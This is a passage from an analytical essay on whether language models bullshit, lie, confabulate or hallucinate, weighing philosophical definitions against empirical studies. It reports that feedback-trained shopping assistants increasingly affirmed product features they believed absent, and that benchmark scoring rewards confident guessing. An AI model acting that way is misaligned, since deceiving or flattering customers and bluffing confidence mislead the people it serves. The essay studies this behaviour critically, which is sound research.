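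The second half of this argument relies on inferring a model's aims from its training to predict text. As we have seen, the goal of training doesn't determine how a model achieves it, and later training can reward other things. We can test whether a model is indifferent to the truth by asking questions that many people get wrong. For example, many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A system that aimed only to sound like a person might well say "Sydney", while one that aimed at the truth would say "Canberra" if it had the information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that training after the prediction stage reduces some common misconceptions. This counts against complete indifference, although a system could also learn to avoid misconceptions because people rate them badly.

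The case for hard bullshit needs more assumptions. Hicks and colleagues aren't confident that chatbots have intentions, but they compare training to artificial selection, such as breeding dogs for a task. They note that some philosophers have long linked selection to the way human and animal minds are directed at things. They argue that if training has given ChatGPT a goal, it is to pass as an ordinary conversation partner. ChatGPT would then be trying to make readers think they are dealing with something that has beliefs and intentions.

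Hard bullshit would require an intention to give readers a false impression, and presumably some way of representing what they will think. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France and says so, a reader who takes it to be expressing a belief is not mistaken. So anyone who charges a model with hard bullshit has to say that it has an aim but lacks the other attitudes it appears to have.

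### Whether a machine can be indifferent

Some critics think that even the charge of soft bullshit assumes too much. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. According to Wyatt, the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) similarly argue that only something that could care about the truth can be indifferent to it, and that it is highly contentious whether a language model could care.

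Hicks and colleagues reply that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. They accept that this definition is incomplete, because a rock also lacks that concern and nobody would call it a bullshitter. They think a model differs from a rock because it produces sentences that look like claims about the world. It also differs from a pen or a dictionary, which can help someone write bullshit but can't compose any.

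This reply works if "indifferent" means only that nothing in the system aims at truth. Soft bullshit then requires no beliefs, intentions or capacity to care. But the charge loses much of its force as criticism, because we blame a bullshitter partly for neglecting the truth when he could have attended to it. A general indifference to truth also can't explain why a model gives one answer rather than another. By this definition, answering "Paris" to the plain question is as much soft bullshit as answering "New York" after the encyclopedia sentence.

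### Judging the answer instead of the speaker

Gunkel and Coghlan propose that we apply the word "bullshit" to what a model writes, regardless of how the text was produced. On their definition, an answer is bullshit if it has flaws such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic or a false air of profundity. Wyatt gives two examples of how this separates good answers from bad ones. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on theories of truth, and none of them exists. He asks Claude to review one of his own drafts, and it finds real flaws in his arguments. Hicks and colleagues would have to call both responses bullshit, but only the list of articles is.

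The philosopher Florian Cova (2024) has a more detailed account of this kind, which Wyatt also describes. In one of his cases, an English-speaking visitor to a French restaurant points to a dish on the menu. The waiter calls it "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and then brings sardines in oil. An experienced diner could have worked out from the name what was in the dish, so whoever wrote the menu was not indifferent to the truth. The name is bullshit because it makes the dish sound much grander than it is. Cova defines a claim as bullshit if it seems to contribute something interesting to an inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked closely would find it much less interesting.

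Wyatt simplifies this by calling a claim bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He then defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. This definition applies to a language model without any assumption that the model communicates, cares about anything or is aware of anything.

A travel company could use such a definition to check its booking assistant without deciding whether the assistant has beliefs. The result depends on the question, as it should. The answer "New York" helps a user who wants to know what the encyclopedia says, but not one who wants to know where to find the French parliament.

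But Wyatt's definition doesn't distinguish between a lie, an honest mistake and careless talk. If a friend sincerely misremembers the time of the last train and we miss it, her answer didn't further any aim of our inquiry, so by this definition it was bullshit. If the careless contestant happens to say "Paris", his answer does help, so it isn't bullshit. Wyatt can add that the contestant was still bullshitting if his way of answering usually produces useless claims. But the definition would still ignore belief, so we couldn't use it to work out whether the model that answered "New York" believed the answer was Paris, or to choose between fragments and their rivals.

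Researchers also disagree about how far to generalise from bad answers. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, wants concepts for particular faulty outputs and uses instead of a blanket judgment on the technology. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, similarly asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI system.

Judging outputs is also harder than it sounds. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, had people label responses for four faults: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest", claims without evidence, and statements that are true but misleading. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the labellers' agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18. Another language model matched the majority's label 70 to 90% of the time, but the majority was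 often narrow.

### An index of indifference

Liang and colleagues also try to measure indifference to truth itself. For each statement, they need two numbers. One is the model's belief, p, which they estimate by asking a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of the first token of the response. The other is what the model claims when it talks to a user, y, which is 1 if it affirms the statement and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

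BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model affirms, μ₀ is the average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it affirms. The correlation r is close to 1 if the model affirms what it believes and denies the rest, and close to −1 if it systematically says the opposite of what it believes. The index is near 0 in both cases, because what the model says depends on what it believes. It is near 1 when the two are unrelated.

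Suppose a shop's assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to 50 claims about its products and 0.1 to another 50 (the example and arithmetic are the author's own):

| What the assistant tells customers | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms the 50 claims it believes and denies the others | 1 | 0 |
| Denies the 50 claims it believes and affirms the others | −1 | 0 |
| Affirms 40 claims from each group | 0 | 1 |
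| Affirms all 50 claims it believes and 40 of the others | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Affirms everything | Undefined | Undefined |

An assistant that affirms everything it believes and 40 things it disbelieves may know exactly which of its claims are false, like a salesman who lies about most of his products' defects. The index still places it two-thirds of the way towards complete indifference, so selective lying can be mistaken for bullshit. The index can't be calculated for an assistant that says yes to everything, although that looks like an extreme case of indifference.

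The researchers applied the index to small Llama models before and after training on human feedback. This version of the training rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants in 1,200 scenarios where the user could see only the prices. For a separate test, the researchers took the cheapest product in each scenario and controlled what the assistant knew about a feature the user wanted. This table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature:

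| What the assistant knew | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

On the original scenarios, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it. The share of responses that users gave the top rating rose by 48% to more than 80%.

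The assistant that knew nothing about the feature best fits Frankfurt's description of bullshit, because it had no belief for its claim to express or contradict. A false claim looks more like a lie when the assistant's instructions listed the feature as missing. Neither case requires a second belief about the product. The training made both kinds of false claim more common, which suggests that how much a model's answers depend on the truth is determined partly by what its developers reward. The experiment doesn't show that feedback always has this effect, since developers can reward accuracy instead.

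Larger models scored even higher in another set of scenarios, where an assistant had to discuss something with a known drawback, such as a risky investment fund. GPT-4o mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987. But these scores are hard to interpret because the researchers used only scenarios that mentioned a drawback. If a model recognises the drawback every time, its belief hardly varies, so its claims have little to correlate with. The index would be undefined for a model that honestly admitted every drawback, because the model would always give the same answer.

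The Bullshit Index cannot show that models have no beliefs, because its calculation starts with an estimate of what the model believes. If models have no beliefs, p is only the probability of a token in a multiple-choice test, and the index compares two kinds of output. Liang and colleagues recognise this. They reject the view that AI systems lack beliefs in any meaningful sense, and they treat models as agents with "effective" beliefs and intentions. Calling a model a bullshitter because it has no beliefs and calling it one because of its Bullshit Index therefore rely on incompatible assumptions.

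Even if p is a good estimate, a high index has several explanations. Like MASK's two kinds of prompt, the multiple-choice test and the sales conversation are two rows of an access table. When selling, the model might be indifferent to the truth, lie about some products, play the part of a salesman, or have a fragment that is active only then. A correlation between the two rows can't separate these explanations. We would also need to know what else the model does while selling, such as whether it orders the product for a customer who can't use it without the missing feature.

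### What people mean by hallucination

A person who hallucinates experiences something that isn't there. Someone with a high fever may see a cat on her bed, whether or not she believes it is real. A language model answering a question about France isn't perceiving anything, so "hallucination" can only be a metaphor. Hicks and colleagues think it is a bad one because it suggests that the model has malfunctioned, when the same process produces both its true and its false answers. It also suggests that better inputs would solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which giving models access to search reduced false answers but didn't eliminate them.

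Some writers prefer "confabulation". A patient with severe memory loss may say that he spent the morning at the office when he has been in hospital for weeks. He isn't trying to deceive anyone, and he doesn't notice that he has filled a gap in his memory. A person who guesses, however, knows that she is unsure, and she is bluffing if she hides it.

These descriptions require different beliefs about the subject, and also different beliefs about what one knows:

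| Description | Belief about the subject | Belief about one's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The false answer is true | I know this |
| Confabulation | The false answer is true | I remember this |
| Guess | Nothing settled | I'm not sure |
| Bluff | Nothing settled | I'm not sure, but I'll sound sure |
| Bullshit | Anything or nothing | Anything or nothing |

Researchers usually define hallucination without mentioning beliefs. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood and note that it differs fundamentally from the human experience. They also mention a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. After the encyclopedia sentence, "New York" agrees with the prompt but contradicts the world, while "Paris" does the reverse, at least if the user wanted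 to know what the encyclopedia says.

*Innovation* (2026) also defines hallucination without reference to truth. In the mathematical framework it adopts, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce, and a hallucination is any statement that it couldn't. If Wikipedia gave only New York as the capital of France, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it said "Paris". The definition is useful for proving theorems about learning, but we can't use it to determine whether a model is wrong, let alone whether it believes its answer.

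### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for lead author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Nobody would conclude from these answers that the model had three beliefs about his birthday. In terms of possible worlds, the belief state of someone with no information about the date would include worlds for every date, and each answer she gave would be a guess.

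They argue that errors like this would arise even if the training text contained no falsehoods. They compare producing statements with the easier task of sorting them. Suppose we mix equal numbers of valid statements from the training text and random errors. We can use any language model to sort them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

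err ≥ 2 × err_s − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of errors in what the model produces, err_s is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold, and is usually small after pre-training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. If a model sorts 40% of birthday statements wrongly, the error rate in those it produces will be at least about 79% minus δ.

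How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in the sample, many more probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a pre-trained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts δ and other corrections, which come to about two percentage points without δ when there are 100 million training examples.

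A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know", but then it would predict its training text badly. Kalai and colleagues argue that not every system has to hallucinate. A database that answers a fixed set of questions and says "I don't know" to all others never would. They think assistants still hallucinate because of how developers evaluate models. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

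"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling models how confident they should be before they answer. With a threshold of t, a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would score 0. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% confident then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. At 95% confidence it expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

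This explanation conflicts with the charge of bullshit more than it may appear to. Someone who guesses to score well on a test isn't indifferent to the truth, since she gives whichever answer she thinks most likely to be right. She does disregard the difference between knowing and guessing. We can look for this kind of guessing in a model by comparing its answers to questions about which it has a little information with its answers to questions about which it has none. A guesser will do better on the first group, while someone indifferent to the truth need not. But a good guesser must have credences, or something like them, so the charge of guessing assumes more about a model's internal structure than the charge of soft bullshit does.

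### The signal that a name is familiar

A model can say "I don't know" at the right times only if something inside it distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something we can describe, and for how those features influence one another.

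*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude refuses to answer by default, according to a summary in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*. A feature for known entities suppresses the refusal, and when it activates by mistake, the model makes something up. A review of the paper gives Michael Jordan as an example of a name that activates such features. The researchers checked their findings by strengthening or suppressing features to see whether the model's behaviour changed. However, their method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so other hallucinations may have other causes.

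Recognising a person's name is a poor guide to whether one knows a particular fact about them. Suppose a model has learned a lot about a scientist's papers but has never seen her birthday. If her name is enough to suppress the refusal, the model will produce a plausible date. Similarly, a person can start introducing someone because the face is so familiar, then realise that she can't remember the name.

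If we describe this in terms of belief, the model has no false belief about the birthday before it answers. At most, it wrongly believes that it knows the date. That is closer to confabulation than to bluffing, because a bluffer knows that she is unsure. This explanation is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' incentive-based one. Training that rewards guesses could make a model less likely to refuse, for example by making its familiarity signal too easy to trigger.

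Other researchers have found directions in a chat model's activations that mark entities as known or unknown. By steering the model along these directions, they could make it invent answers about unknown entities or refuse questions about entities it knew. They also found that the signal for an unknown entity interferes with the attention heads that retrieve facts about it.

### Ignorance and divided access

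These experiments suggest a distinction between two kinds of wrong answer. When a model invents a birthday it never learned, one incomplete belief state explains the error, and the model has no correct date to hold as a second belief. But a model can also answer wrongly when the right answer is available somewhere in the network, and then we have to ask why that information didn't guide its answer.

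Some errors are hard to classify. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word and counted one. As with the r's in "strawberry", the model receives the word in chunks. Even if it has the spelling, it still has to count the Ds, and a model that answers at once may not have done so. This is a failure to infer the number from the spelling, and it gives us no reason to think the model also believes the word has two Ds.

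In other cases, the right information seems to be present but to have too little influence. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, probes did better than the models' own answers. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes another case in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations represent whether a question has an answer, but this representation is separate from the model's tendency to decline to answer. A model like this could represent a question as unanswerable and still answer it.

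We could call that bullshit, since the model has relevant information and disregards it. We could also call it divided access, since the information is available for some tasks but not for the decision to answer. But divided access may involve only missing information, as when Lucille recognised a name she couldn't produce. The model has contradictory beliefs only if it also relies on a wrong answer as a believer would.

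A researcher could separate these cases by asking about the same fact in several ways:

| What the researcher does | The model is ignorant | It has the answer but can't reach it | It has two conflicting beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the open question in twenty new conversations | Scattered wrong answers, or one default guess | Wrong answers or "I don't know" | The same wrong answer |
| Offers four possible answers | Right about a quarter of the time | Usually right | Still picks the wrong answer |
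| Switches to another language or task | No improvement | May answer correctly | Reliably gives the right answer |
| Asks what follows from the answer | Answers that form no pattern | Mostly correct answers, if the cues help | Answers that fit whichever belief is active |

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthdays of 40 people and it gets all of them wrong. She then offers four dates for each person, one of which is correct. If the model has no information about the birthdays, it should pick about 10 correct dates by chance, and a result above 18 would be unusual. If it picks 30, it had information that the open question didn't bring out. This still wouldn't show that it had believed any of the wrong dates it first gave.

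A stable wrong answer isn't enough to show that a model holds two beliefs either. The model may always guess 1 January when it has no information, or it may have learned one false date from its training text and never learned the right one. The last column of the table applies only if the model also reliably gives the right date in other circumstances that the researcher can specify in advance.

Ignorance can't explain the answer "New York", because the model answers "Paris" when the prompt doesn't mention the encyclopedia. The model also doesn't need to invent anything, since the prompt supplies the wrong answer. Calling "New York" a hallucination therefore only marks it as false, and doesn't explain why the information about Paris didn't determine what the model wrote.
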